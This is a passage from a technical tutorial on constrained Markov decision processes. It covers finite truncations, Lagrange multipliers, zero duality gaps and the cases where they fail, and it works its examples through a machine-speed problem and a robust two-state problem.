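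A discounted queue has a simple Lyapunov function. Suppose the cost is the queue length s, at most one customer arrives per step, and γ = 0.9. With w(s) = s + 20, the discounted value of w at the next step is at most 0.9(s + 21), which is at most 0.945w(s). The expected discounted value of w therefore shrinks geometrically, so every policy has a finite cost even though the cost function is unbounded. If the queue could double at every step, the discounted cost could be infinite.

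Stationary policies remain sufficient in many of these models. In *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, Altman proved this for discounted problems with countably many states, whatever the recurrent classes. The 1996 paper *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives conditions for total cost. Without absorption, a stationary policy may not reproduce another policy's occupancy. With finitely many actions, Dufour and Piunovskiy's recovery formula gives a stationary policy that takes each action in each state no more often than the original policy does, so its total costs are no higher if the one-step costs are non-negative.

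### Cutting an infinite model down to a finite one

A computer needs a finite model, so the modeller keeps only N states and chooses what happens when the process leaves them. This choice matters most when a budget is tight. For example, a process with no decisions moves through states 0, 1, 2, … one step at a time. State 0 costs 2 and every other state costs 1. With γ = 0.8, the normalized cost is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the process exactly meets a budget of 1.2.

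| Truncation to 10 states | Normalized cost | Within the budget of 1.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Send the process back to state 0 when it leaves | 1.224 | no |
| Stop the process when it leaves | 1.093 | yes |

Under the first rule, the finite problem is infeasible for every N, although its cost converges to 1.2. Convergence theorems often assume Slater's condition for this reason, because slack in the budget absorbs the error. But Altman's 1998 sequel to his paper on total cost, also called *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, gives a finite-state approximation for transient models that he says needs no condition of Slater's type.

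Under the second rule, the finite optima converge to the true optimum if costs are non-negative and action sets are finite. Stopping early can only lower a cost, so every feasible policy stays feasible in the truncated problem, and the finite optimum is at most the true one. As N grows, some subsequence of the optimal truncated policies converges to a limit policy. For any fixed M, the limit policy's cost within the first M states is at most the budget, and letting M grow gives the same bound for its full cost. The limit policy is therefore feasible. By the same argument, its objective cost is at most the limit of the finite optima, so that limit equals the true optimum.

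The policy computed for a particular N may exceed the budget in the full model because the truncation misses some of the cost. If the queue above starts empty and is truncated to 100 states, it can't leave those states before step 100, so the missed normalized cost is at most 0.9^100 × (100 + 9), or about 0.003. Tightening the budget by that amount keeps the policy within the original budget in the full model, provided the tightened problem is feasible.

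Altman also approximated finite queues by infinite ones. An infinite queue can be easier to solve than a large finite one because it has no boundary at a full buffer. In *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, he used the optimal policy for infinite queues to construct a nearly optimal rule for assigning priorities among several finite queues.

### Continuous states and continuous time

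If the state is a position or a temperature, the occupancy becomes a measure over a continuous space and the sums become integrals. The modeller can divide the space into cells and solve the finite linear program for them. *Approximations for constrained Markov decision problems* (2018) proves that, for compact state spaces, the discounted optimum of the finite model converges to the true one, and gives a method for computing nearly optimal policies under further continuity conditions. For average cost, it assumes drift and minorization conditions, which make the effect of the starting state decay geometrically under every stationary policy. Dufour and Piunovskiy's first assumption also no longer holds automatically. Random noise with a density satisfies it, but deterministic motion usually does not.

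In continuous time, actions set the rates of transitions. Suppose a machine earns 3 per hour while running fast and breaks down at a rate of 0.5 per hour, with a discount rate of 0.1. Discounting is equivalent to stopping the process at random at a rate of 0.1 per hour, so the first event, a breakdown or a stop, comes after 1/0.6 hours on average. The machine earns 5 on average before then, and the event is a breakdown with probability 5/6. Each event can therefore be treated as one step of a discrete problem. This conversion is harder when there is no discounting and some action has a transition rate of zero, because the process can then stay in one state forever. Zhang (2014), in *Sufficiency of stationary policies for constrained continuous-time Markov decision processes*, proves that stationary policies still suffice for non-negative costs under continuity and finiteness conditions. One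 application is minimizing the duration of an epidemic, where discounting has no obvious meaning. If rates are unbounded, infinitely many transitions may happen in finite time. Guo and Song (2011), in *Discounted Continuous-Time Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces*, rule this out by assuming there is a function of the state that grows without limit but whose expected growth rate is at most linear in its own value.

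### What to check first

To check a finite total-cost model, one can delete the states that no policy can reach and maximize Σx(s,a) over the flow constraints, without budgets. If the maximum is finite, every policy ends the process and every solution of the linear program corresponds to a policy. If it is unbounded, the process can run forever under some policy. The next check is to maximize the reward and minimize each cost separately, again without budgets. If one of these problems is unbounded, the model contains a loop that adds reward or reduces a cost on every pass. This is often a modelling mistake, such as a missing fuel cost. If the loop is real, evaluating the recovered policy directly and comparing its reward with the program's value can reveal an error. In the van example, the policy's reward is 10 and the program's value is 14.

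With infinitely many states, the first thing to check is the sign of the costs. If they are non-negative, or discounted and bounded below, the remaining conditions are mild: compact action sets, continuous transitions and one feasible policy. Otherwise, one can look for a Lyapunov function that both satisfies the Lyapunov inequality and has an expected value that vanishes over time.

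## Lagrange multipliers and the zero duality gap

The linear programs so far have occupancies as their unknowns. Each has a dual, a second linear program whose unknowns include one Lagrange multiplier for every budget. The multiplier measures how much extra reward a slightly larger budget would bring. We can use the multipliers and occupancies together to prove that a solution is optimal. Below, R(π) and C_i(π) are the normalized discounted reward and costs of a policy π.

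### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

Put a price λ_i ≥ 0 on each unit of cost i. The Lagrangian is the reward minus the price of every overshoot, plus the price of every unused part of a budget:

L(π,λ) = R(π) − Σ_i λ_i (C_i(π) − d_i).

Suppose an opponent picks the prices after seeing the policy, and wants L to be as low as possible. Against a feasible policy the best choice is λ = 0, which leaves R(π). Against an infeasible one the opponent can raise the price of the broken budget without limit and push L to minus infinity. The constrained problem is therefore the same as maximizing over π the minimum of L over λ, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains. The dual problem reverses the order. The opponent commits to prices first, the decision-maker responds with the best policy, and the result is the dual function

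g(λ) = max_π L(π,λ).

The dual problem is to find the λ ≥ 0 that makes g(λ) smallest. Its value is never below the constrained optimum. If π is feasible and λ ≥ 0, then

R(π) ≤ R(π) − Σ_i λ_i (C_i(π) − d_i), because no term in the sum is positive,

and the right side is L(π,λ), which is at most g(λ).

This is weak duality. It needs no assumption about the model or the class of policies, so any λ, even a guess, gives a valid upper bound. Baas and colleagues computed an upper bound of this kind for their clinical-trial design.

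Computing g(λ) for a fixed λ is an ordinary MDP without constraints. Reward and costs share one occupancy measure, so

L(π,λ) = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) [ r(s,a) − Σ_i λ_i c_i(s,a) ] + Σ_i λ_i d_i.

The last sum does not depend on the policy. The rest is the objective of an MDP with the single reward r − Σ_i λ_i c_i, for which some deterministic policy is optimal.

The machine with γ = 0.8 and a repair budget of 1/7 has only two deterministic policies, "always fast" and "always slow". Always fast earns 15/7 with a repair share of 2/7, so its score at multiplier λ is (15 − 2λ)/7. Always slow scores 1 for every λ.

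| Price λ | Score of always fast | Score of always slow | Constant λ/7 | Upper bound g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.14 | 1 | 0 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.86 |

The lowest bound is 11/7, at λ = 4, which equals the optimum of the linear program. In any finite model, g is the maximum of finitely many straight lines, one for each deterministic policy, so it is convex. The slope of each line is the unused part of the budget under that policy. The best response exceeds the budget by 1/7 when λ < 4, so g falls there, and leaves 1/7 unused when λ > 4, so g rises.

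### The dual linear program

We can write the whole dual problem as one linear program. Fix λ and let V be any function of the state that satisfies

V(s) ≥ r(s,a) − Σ_i λ_i c_i(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every available pair (s,a).

Then V(s) is at least the unnormalized penalized value of every policy started in s. To see this, apply the inequality to the first step, then to the V(s′) on the right, and so on. After n steps the remainder has the factor γ^n, which tends to zero. The optimal value function of the penalized MDP satisfies the inequality too, so it is the smallest V that does. Minimizing the average of V over the starting distribution therefore gives the optimal penalized value. Adding the constant and minimizing over the prices as well gives the dual program:

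minimize (1−γ) Σ_s μ(s) V(s) + Σ_i d_i λ_i

subject to the inequality above for every available pair (s,a), and λ_i ≥ 0 for every i.

The variables of the dual linear program are a value function V and n Lagrange multipliers. V is not scaled by 1−γ and may be negative. The dual has S + n variables, far fewer than the SA occupancies of the original program, but it has one inequality for each state-action pair.

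For the machine, the program is to minimize 0.2V(Working) + λ/7 subject to

V(Working) ≥ 3 + 0.8 [ ½V(Working) + ½V(Repair) ] (fast)

V(Working) ≥ 1 + 0.8V(Working) (slow)

V(Repair) ≥ −λ + 0.8V(Working) (repair)

and λ ≥ 0. The slow inequality requires V(Working) ≥ 5. Putting the repair inequality into the fast one gives 0.28V(Working) ≥ 3 − 0.4λ. Up to λ = 4 this second limit is the tighter one, and each extra unit of price lowers the objective by 0.2 × 0.4/0.28 = 2/7 and raises it by 1/7. Past λ = 4 the value stays at 5 and a higher price only adds to the objective. The solution is

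λ* = 4, V(Working) = 5, V(Repair) = 0,

with the value 0.2 × 5 + 4/7 = 11/7.

Algorithms that learn from experience often keep both the occupancies and the multipliers as unknowns. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) puts both the flow constraints and the budgets into the Lagrangian. This Lagrangian is separately linear in the occupancies and in the pair (V,λ), and a learner can estimate every term from sampled transitions without an explicit model of the transition probabilities.

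### The multiplier as a price

Let R*(d) be the highest reward attainable with budget d. For the machine,

R*(d) = 1 + 4d for d between 0 and 2/7, and 15/7 for any larger d.

The slope is λ*. One more unit of repair time allows 2.5 more units of fast running. Together these replace 3.5 units of slow running, so the reward increases by 7.5 − 3.5 = 4. An operator should therefore pay up to 4 per unit of extra repair time, and nothing once the budget passes 2/7. For this reason economists call λ* a shadow price.

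The same reasoning explains the penalty at which the two speeds tied when γ was 0.9. For any γ above zero, they tie at a penalty of (4−γ)/γ, about 3.44 at γ = 0.9, and this is the multiplier for every budget that some policies exceed and others stay below. The machine has a single multiplier for these budgets because it has only two deterministic policies. A larger model has many, and R* is then a concave function made of several linear pieces, so the multiplier falls in steps as the budget grows.

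At a kink, the multiplier is not unique. With d = 2/7, g(λ) equals 15/7 for every λ from 0 to 4. The endpoints are the slopes on either side of the kink, since reducing the budget lowers the optimal value by 4 per unit and increasing it gains nothing. A solver returns one of these multipliers without warning that there are others, so it is worth solving the problem again with a slightly different budget before spending money based on the result.

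Tercan and Ozay use the dual solution to compute an upper bound on the optimum under a changed budget without solving again. The budgets appear only in the objective of the dual program, so the old V and λ still satisfy its constraints, and the bound for a new budget d′ is (1−γ) Σ_s μ(s)V(s) + Σ_i λ_i d′_i. For the machine, this is 1 + 4d′. The bound equals the optimum up to d′ = 2/7 and exceeds it after that. At d′ = 0.4, the bound is 2.6 and the optimum is about 2.14.

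λ* is the same whether reward and cost are both normalized or both raw. If only one of them is normalized, λ* is wrong by a factor of 1−γ or 1/(1−γ), which for the machine gives 0.8 or 20 instead of 4.

### Why the gap is zero in a finite model

Strong duality, or a zero duality gap, is a standard property of convex problems, in which one maximizes a concave function over a convex set. A CMDP is not convex in the action probabilities. Suppose a policy earns a reward only if it chooses "go" in two successive states, which it does with probabilities p and q. It then earns the reward with probability pq. Never going gives 0 and always going gives 1, but the policy halfway between them, with p = q = 1/2, gives 1/4. A concave function would give at least 1/2 there, so the expected reward is not concave.

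Averaging the occupancy measures of the same two policies does give 1/2. Only the always-go policy reaches the second state, so the average corresponds to p = 1/2 and q = 1. Concavity fails because of the choice of variables, and it holds in occupancy measures because reward and costs are linear in them.

The proof for finite models takes three steps:

1. The constrained optimum over all policies equals the value of the linear program in x, because the solutions of the flow constraints are exactly the occupancy measures of policies.
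2. The linear program is bounded, since the shares add up to one. If it is also feasible, the duality theorem of linear programming says that its dual has an optimal solution with the same value.
3. For each λ, the smallest value of the dual program over V is g(λ). The dual program and the dual problem therefore have the same value.

The zero duality gap does not require slack in the budgets. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes that strong duality holds for any feasible linear program.

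The same argument applies to the long-run average-cost program, with the complications about stationary policies described earlier. For multichain models, *The Linear Program approach in multi-chain Markov Decision Process revisited* derives the linear program from an equivalent unconstrained Lagrange formulation.

### Continuous states and actions

The duality theorem for finite linear programs doesn't cover continuous states and actions, such as a robot's position and the force on its joints. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that discounted problems with compact sets of states and actions have no duality gap if all rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has slack in every budget (Slater's condition). Their proof uses the perturbation function, which is R*(b) as a function of the list of budgets b = (b_1,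 …, b_n).

The proof by Paternain and colleagues first shows that R*, the optimal reward as a function of the budgets, is concave. Suppose policies π and π′ are optimal for two lists of budgets, b and b′, and have occupancy measures x and x′. The set of occupancy measures is convex, a result the paper takes from an earlier theorem, so for any weight w between 0 and 1 some policy has the occupancy measure wx + (1−w)x′. Costs and rewards are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy meets the budgets wb + (1−w)b′ and earns wR*(b) + (1−w)R*(b′). The best policy for those budgets earns at least as much, so R* is concave. If either list of budgets is unattainable, its optimum counts as minus infinity and the inequality holds automatically.

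For the step from concavity to strong duality they cite a known result, but the argument is short. Slater's condition places d in the interior of the set of attainable budgets. At such a point a concave function has a plane that touches it from above, so there are slopes λ_i with

R*(b) ≤ R*(d) + Σ_i λ_i (b_i − d_i) for every b.

The slopes are not negative, because a larger budget never lowers the optimum. Now take any policy π, feasible or not, and set b_i = C_i(π). The policy meets these budgets exactly, so R(π) ≤ R*(b), and therefore

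R(π) − Σ_i λ_i (C_i(π) − d_i) ≤ R*(d).

The left side is L(π,λ). Since this holds for every policy, g(λ) ≤ R*(d), and weak duality gives the opposite inequality.

None of this was new for finite models. Altman's 1999 book has the Lagrangian and the dual program, and his 1998 paper, *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, shows that there is no gap for countably many states under appropriate conditions, with discounting as a special case. Hernández-Lerma and González-Hernández treated the discounted problem in *Constrained Markov control processes in Borel spaces* (2003), for a class of spaces that includes the compact sets of the 2019 theorem. The handbook chapter *The Linear Programming Approach* lists their work among several treatments of constrained problems. In the spring of 2019, *A convex programming approach for discrete-time Markov decision processes* already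 analysed constrained total-reward problems as convex programs, with Slater's condition stated for occupation measures.

Paternain and colleagues present the size of the duality gap as an open question, and call their result "not immediate" because the objective is not convex. The result is not immediate in the space of policies, where people who train neural networks work, but it is much more so in the space of occupancy measures. Their main contributions were a compact proof for people who train neural networks, an extension to policies with finitely many parameters, which holds only approximately, and a link to the primal-dual algorithms then in use, which adjust the policy and multipliers together. They also point out that the theorem does not provide a way to solve the problem. The dual problem is convex and has only one unknown per constraint, but evaluating g(λ) still requires solving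 an MDP, which may be intractable.

For optimal values, penalties and budgets give the same trade-offs between reward and cost. This equivalence is less useful for finding policies, because no penalty makes the machine's best policy under a budget the only optimal one.

The theorem has become a standard citation, sometimes where it isn't needed. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) cites it for strong duality in a model with finitely many states, actions and steps, where linear programming is enough. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) makes better use of it. That paper replaces each reward r with t − (t − r)₊/β, where t is a threshold and (t − r)₊ = max(t − r, 0). With t fixed, the new reward is still a bounded function of state and action, so the problem is an ordinary CMDP and the theorem applies unchanged.

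### What Slater's condition is for

In a finite model, Slater's condition keeps the optimal multipliers bounded. With a repair budget of 0, no policy for the machine satisfies the constraint strictly, so the condition fails. The duality gap is still zero, since g(λ) equals the optimum of 1 for every λ ≥ 4, but the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded. The same happens whenever no policy satisfies all the constraints strictly. Some combination of multipliers can increase forever without changing the dual value, and an algorithm that raises a multiplier after each violation may never converge.

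In infinite models, the duality gap can be positive. Suppose a model has one state, where doing nothing has reward 0 and cost 0, and action n has reward 1 and cost 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. With a budget of 0, doing nothing is the only feasible choice, so the optimum is 0. But for every multiplier λ ≥ 0, the penalized reward 1 − λ/n approaches 1 as n grows, so every upper bound is at least 1 and the gap is 1. Any positive budget d removes the gap, because an action with n ≥ 1/d meets the budget and earns 1.

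Compact action sets and continuous rewards and costs rule this example out, because the limit of the actions would have to earn 1 at no cost. The duality gap is then zero, but an optimal multiplier may still not exist. Suppose the operator chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, earns a and incurs a cost of a². With budget d the optimum is √d, whose slope at d = 0 is infinite. For d = 0, the dual function is 1/(4λ) when λ ≥ 1/2, which approaches the optimum of 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. With d = 0.01, speed 0 costs less than the budget, and the multiplier λ = 5 gives 1/20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is the optimum.

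The same difficulty can also appear in finite models with nonlinear constraints. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) considers objectives and constraints that are concave functions of the occupancy measure, and relies on Slater's condition and a convex set of occupancy measures for strong duality and a bounded multiplier. In the machine example, a limit d on the *square* of the repair share would make the optimum 1 + 4√d for small d. At d = 0 no finite multiplier would suffice, although the constraint allows the same policies as a limit of 0 on the share itself.

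### How large the multiplier can be

Suppose some policy π̄ keeps every cost at least ξ below its budget. At the optimal prices, strong duality gives

R*(d) = g(λ*) ≥ L(π̄,λ*) ≥ R(π̄) + ξ Σ_i λ*_i,

and therefore

Σ_i λ*_i ≤ (R*(d) − R(π̄)) / ξ.

If the normalized reward lies between 0 and 1, the optimal Lagrange multipliers sum to at most 1/ξ. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) uses this form of the bound.

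For the machine, the always-slow policy earns 1 and leaves the whole budget of 1/7 unused, so the bound is (11/7 − 1)/(1/7) = 4, which equals λ*. This calculation requires the constrained optimum, 11/7. We can compute the unconstrained optimum, 15/7, in advance, and using it instead gives a bound of 8. Using only that rewards lie between 0 and 3 gives 21. A small extra calculation can therefore narrow the search range for λ.

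Algorithms usually search for λ* over a range that extends somewhat beyond the bound. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, solve an average-reward problem through discounted ones, and their guarantee requires the upper end of the search range to be strictly above λ*. Their method also works without a known margin ξ if small violations are acceptable. They loosen the budget by a fraction of the permitted violation ε, which gives slack to any policy that met the original budget and so caps the multiplier at 9/ε. If the budget must hold exactly, the number of samples grows with 1/ξ², and they prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case. A margin of 0.1 then requires roughly a hundred times as many samples as a margin of 1.

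The margin ξ also limits how much reward is lost by tightening the budgets. If every budget is tightened by κ ≤ ξ, we can mix the optimal occupancy measure with that of π̄, giving π̄ the weight κ/ξ. The mixture meets the tighter budgets and lowers the reward by (κ/ξ)(R*(d) − R(π̄)). For the machine with κ = 0.01, the always-slow policy gets weight 0.07 and the loss is 0.04. Bai and colleagues tighten the constraints in this way so that learning errors do not cause violations. Their method comes within ε of the optimal reward with no violation, using a number of samples that grows like 1/ε². The best earlier method with no violation needed 1/ε⁵.

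Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, use the multiplier to control a modelling error. Their decision-maker sees only noisy observations of the state, and the planner treats the last l observations and actions as if they were the state. If old observations lose their influence by a factor 1−κ per step, the raw reward and cost are off by at most δ = 2(1−κ)^l/(1−γ)². Planning with a budget lowered by δ keeps the real cost within its limit, and the bound on λ* limits the loss of reward to

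δ + 2δ / ((1−γ)(ξ − 2δ)).

Here ξ is the margin in raw units, and each step's reward is at most 1. With γ = 0.9, κ = 1/2, ξ = 1 and l = 20, the loss is at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 10. However, even two observations and two actions give about two trillion full-length windows. With l = 10 there are two million, but the bound on the loss rises to 6.6. The experiments, which use small grid worlds, are consistent with the theory, though the guarantee is useful only when old observations lose their influence quickly.

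### Checking a claimed solution

Suppose someone presents a policy π and prices λ ≥ 0 and claims that π is optimal. It is enough to check three things:

- π meets every budget.
- π is optimal for the unconstrained MDP with reward r − Σ_i λ_i c_i, from the given starting distribution.
- Every budget with a positive price is used up exactly.

The last condition is complementary slackness. Together they imply that for any feasible π′,

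R(π′) ≤ L(π′,λ) ≤ L(π,λ) = R(π).

The first inequality is weak duality, the second follows from the optimality of π in the penalized MDP, and the equality holds because each term λ_i (C_i(π) − d_i) is zero. This proof uses no duality theorem, so it is also valid in infinite models. For finite models, the duality theorem guarantees that a correct solution always has such multipliers, so a failed search for them points to an error.

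With the linear program's output the check is plain arithmetic. Define the slack of a pair (s,a) as the left side minus the right side of its inequality in the dual program. For any x that satisfies the flow constraints, and any V and λ,

upper bound − reward = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) · slack(s,a) + Σ_i λ_i ( d_i − Σ_{s,a} c_i(s,a) x(s,a) ).

It follows from multiplying each slack by x(s,a), summing, and using the flow constraints to replace the terms in V by (1−γ) Σ_s μ(s)V(s). If x meets the budgets and V and λ satisfy the dual constraints, no term on the right is negative. The solution is then optimal exactly when every term is zero, meaning the policy uses only actions with zero slack and every budget with a positive multiplier is exhausted.

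| Pair | x | V(s) | Right side of the dual inequality | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, fast | 5/14 | 5 | 3 + 0.8 × (½ × 5 + ½ × 0) = 5 | 0 |
| Working, slow | 1/2 | 5 | 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 | 0 |
| Repair | 1/7 | 0 | −4 + 0.8 × 5 = 0 | 0 |

The repair share equals the budget of 1/7, so the last term is zero as well, and the solution is optimal.

The formula also gives the distance from the optimum for a wrong answer. Mistakenly mixing the raw and normalized scales gave the machine a feasible policy with a repair share of 1/35. All slacks are still zero, but the budget term is 4 × (1/7 − 1/35) = 16/35, so this policy falls short of the optimum by about 0.46.

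In practice V and λ come from a solver or a learning algorithm and satisfy the dual inequalities only approximately. If the worst violation is ε, adding ε/(1−γ) to V in every state makes them all hold and raises the upper bound by ε. Suppose an algorithm returns V(Working) = 4.9, V(Repair) = 0.1 and λ = 3.9. The dual objective is 1.537, which is below the true optimum of 1.571, so it isn't a valid bound. The fast inequality is violated by 0.1 and the slow one by 0.02. Raising both values by 0.5 gives a valid bound of 1.637. An operator with the policy that earns 1.571 then knows, without solving the problem exactly, that no feasible policy can earn over about 4% more.

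## Where the zero duality gap fails

The proofs of a zero duality gap rely on any weighted average of two allowed policies' occupancy measures also being the occupancy measure of an allowed policy. This property can fail when the decision-maker is restricted to certain policies, such as stationary policies in multichain average-cost models. It can also fail when reward and cost are not computed from the same occupancy measure.

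Such a restriction does not change the dual function, because for fixed multipliers a mixture policy scores the average of its members' scores and so never beats the best of them. If mixtures are allowed and some policy satisfies every constraint with slack, there is no duality gap. The dual value is therefore the highest expected reward the decision-maker could earn within the constraints by drawing one of the allowed policies at random before the start, and the duality gap is the reward lost when such a draw is not possible.

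### Deterministic policies only

Suppose the machine's operator must pick one speed and keep to it. With γ = 0.8 and a repair budget of 1/7, always running fast earns 15/7 but uses twice the budget, so the best feasible deterministic policy is to always run slow, which earns 1.

The dual function still has its minimum of 11/7 at λ = 4, so the gap is 4/7. Tossing a coin once to choose between the two speeds would earn exactly 11/7. For any budget d below 2/7, the gap is 4d, so it approaches 8/7 as d approaches 2/7. At d = 2/7 the always-fast policy becomes feasible and the gap is zero.

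This gap is easy to miss when a program adjusts the multiplier step by step. Suppose the program starts at λ = 3.9 and adds the overshoot to λ after each solve. The best response is always fast, which exceeds the budget by 1/7 and raises λ to about 4.04. Now always slow is best, which leaves 1/7 unused and returns λ to 3.9. The two policies alternate forever. Their average reward is 11/7 and their average repair share is 1/7, so a plot of running averages looks like convergence to a feasible optimum, although neither policy achieves it.

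Alternation alone does not prove that there is a gap, since it also happens when the operator may randomize. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that even without a gap, the current policy may not be nearly optimal when such an iteration is stopped. To test for a gap, one checks whether any allowed policy meets the budget and earns close to the dual value.

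A squared penalty can close the gap. If we subtract 56 times the squared overshoot from the reward and set λ = 0, always fast scores 15/7 − 56/49 = 1, the same as always slow, so the upper bound falls to the true optimum of 1. But the squared term is not linear in the occupancy measure, so dynamic programming no longer finds the best response. *AL-CoLe* (2025) uses a Lagrangian with a quadratic term in supervised learning and proves that, with high probability, the resulting model exceeds each limit by no more than the sampling error.

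### Uncertain transition probabilities

In practice, transition probabilities are estimates. A robust CMDP replaces them with a set of possible values. The policy must meet every budget under the worst values in the set, and it is judged by its worst-case reward. The values that are worst for the reward may differ from those that are worst for a cost, in which case no single occupancy measure gives both the worst-case reward and the worst-case cost.

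*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, here called Home and Away. The process starts at Home, where the agent can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave succeeds with probability q, and the agent knows only that q lies between 1/4 and 3/4. From Away, the process always returns Home on the next step. Each step at Home earns a reward of 1, and the agent must spend at least a share m of its discounted time Away.

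Let γ = 1/2 and let p be the probability of trying to go. The flow constraints give

share Away = pq/(2 + pq), share at Home = 2/(2 + pq).

The reward is lowest when tries succeed most often, at q = 3/4, so the guaranteed reward is 8/(8+3p). The time Away is shortest when they succeed least often, at q = 1/4, so the guaranteed time Away is p/(8+p). With m = 1/20, the agent needs p = 8/19, or about 0.42, and its guaranteed reward is 19/22, or about 0.864.

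For multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is

8/(8+3p) + λ ( p/(8+p) − 1/20 ).

As p rises from 0 to 1, this expression only falls, only rises, or falls and then rises, so its maximum is always at p = 0 or p = 1. The values at these two points are equal when λ = 27/11, which minimizes the dual function.

| Probability of trying to go | Guaranteed reward | Guaranteed time Away | Lagrangian at λ = 27/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
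| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.877 |
| 8/19 (constrained optimum) | 0.864 | 0.050 | 0.864 |
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.111 | 0.877 |

The dual value is 193/220 and the optimum is 190/220, so the gap is 3/220, or about 0.014.

The reason is the shape of the trade-off. If q were known, the reward would be 1 minus the time Away, which is a straight line. Under uncertainty, the best guaranteed reward is (1−m)/(1+2m). This curve sags below the straight line between its ends, and the dual value lies on that line. In general, if q lies between u and U, and k = U/u, then

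gap = km / (1 + (k−1)m) − km (1+γu)/(1+γU).

This is zero if u = U. Otherwise it is positive for every m strictly between 0 and γu/(1+γu), the longest time Away that any policy can guarantee. Ma and colleagues' numerical example, a gap of 21/22, is wrong because it requires half the discounted time to be Away, for which the formula would need p = 8. Their theorem is still correct. With their values of γ and q, the largest actual gap is about 0.0137 on the normalized scale, or 1.6% of the optimum.

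An agent who draws "always go" with probability 9/20 and "always stay" otherwise guarantees the required 5% of time Away and earns 193/220. The agent has to remember the result of the draw, so stationary policies are not enough here, although they are for ordinary discounted CMDPs. In 2024, Zhengfei Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality for robust problems in which the agent draws a deterministic policy at the start of each run. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem. That is fair, but if the agent can make the draw, the changed problem may be the better one to solve.

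"Strong duality" has another meaning in the literature on robust MDPs without budgets. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that some policy and some worst-case transition probabilities are best responses to each other, so it does not matter which is chosen first. That result concerns one objective with one worst case, whereas the reward and the constraint in the example have different worst cases.

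The computed best response jumps between p = 0 and p = 1 as λ crosses 27/11 and never comes near the constrained optimum, p = 8/19. Solving each step more accurately doesn't help, because the constrained optimum does not maximize the Lagrangian for any λ. In an ordinary CMDP, the constrained optimum maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, although other policies may tie with it.

Ma and colleagues propose an algorithm without multipliers. When the current policy violates a constraint, the algorithm works on that constraint. Otherwise it works on the reward, and it keeps the best feasible policy found so far. Its guarantee includes an error proportional to the size of the uncertainty set, a term they added after a reader found a mistake in an earlier version. On a simulated running robot with an energy limit, the algorithm earned more reward within the limit than a robust primal-dual method. This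 comparison covers one task and doesn't show that the duality gap caused the difference. Ma and colleagues note that a primal-dual method may converge despite a gap.

### Policies from a neural network

A neural network with finitely many weights can represent only some policies, and the average of two of these policies' occupancy measures may not be the occupancy measure of any policy the network can represent. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) states that strong duality does not hold in general for such a set of policies.

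Paternain and colleagues call a family of policies ε-universal if, for every policy π, some member π_θ satisfies

Σ_a |π(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)| ≤ ε in every state s,

with an integral instead of the sum for continuous actions. They assume that such a family is available, that rewards and costs are bounded, and that some policy has slack in every budget. Let R* be the optimum over all policies and D_θ the dual value over the family. If rewards are at most B₀ in size and costs at most B, then

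R* ≥ D_θ ≥ R* − (B₀ + B Σ_i λ_i) · ε/(1−γ).

Here λ_i are the optimal multipliers after lowering every budget by Bε/(1−γ).

The upper bound holds because a smaller family can only lower the dual function. For the lower bound, take the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian and its closest match in the family. The match chooses slightly different actions, so it reaches different states. These differences add up over the discounted steps, and the two normalized occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1−γ). Because rewards and costs are bounded, this also bounds the loss. Paternain and colleagues give the same factor for unnormalized sums, but their proof drops a factor of 1/(1−γ), so the factor should be ε/(1−γ)².

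The theorem compares the dual value with R*, whereas the duality gap compares it with the reward of the best feasible policy in the family. The same bound applies to that gap because the family contains a policy that meets the original budgets and earns at least R* minus the bound. That policy is the closest match to the optimal policy for the lowered budgets.

Suppose a network can set the machine's probability of running fast only in steps of 1%. Then ε = 0.01, and with γ = 0.8 the bound is (3 + 4) × 0.01/0.2 = 0.35. The actual gap is only about 0.007, since the best feasible setting, 41%, earns 1.564 and the dual value is 1.571. With steps of 3%, the budget in the theorem would be 1/7 − 0.15, which is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Keeping the bound at 0.35 with γ = 0.99 would require steps of 0.05%. The theorem shows that the gap vanishes as ε tends to zero, but its bound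 is a poor estimate of the gap for a particular network.

Paternain and colleagues also tested how a coarser family of policies affects the duality gap. An agent had to cross a grid over one of two bridges, avoiding the shorter, unsafe one with probability 99%. They grouped neighbouring squares and required the agent to act the same way throughout each group. The gap grew with group size, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

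Later papers have mostly reused the bound. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* extends it to risk-averse objectives with the same factor ε/(1−γ), assuming the family contains a feasible policy.

### Why universal approximation does not settle what training finds

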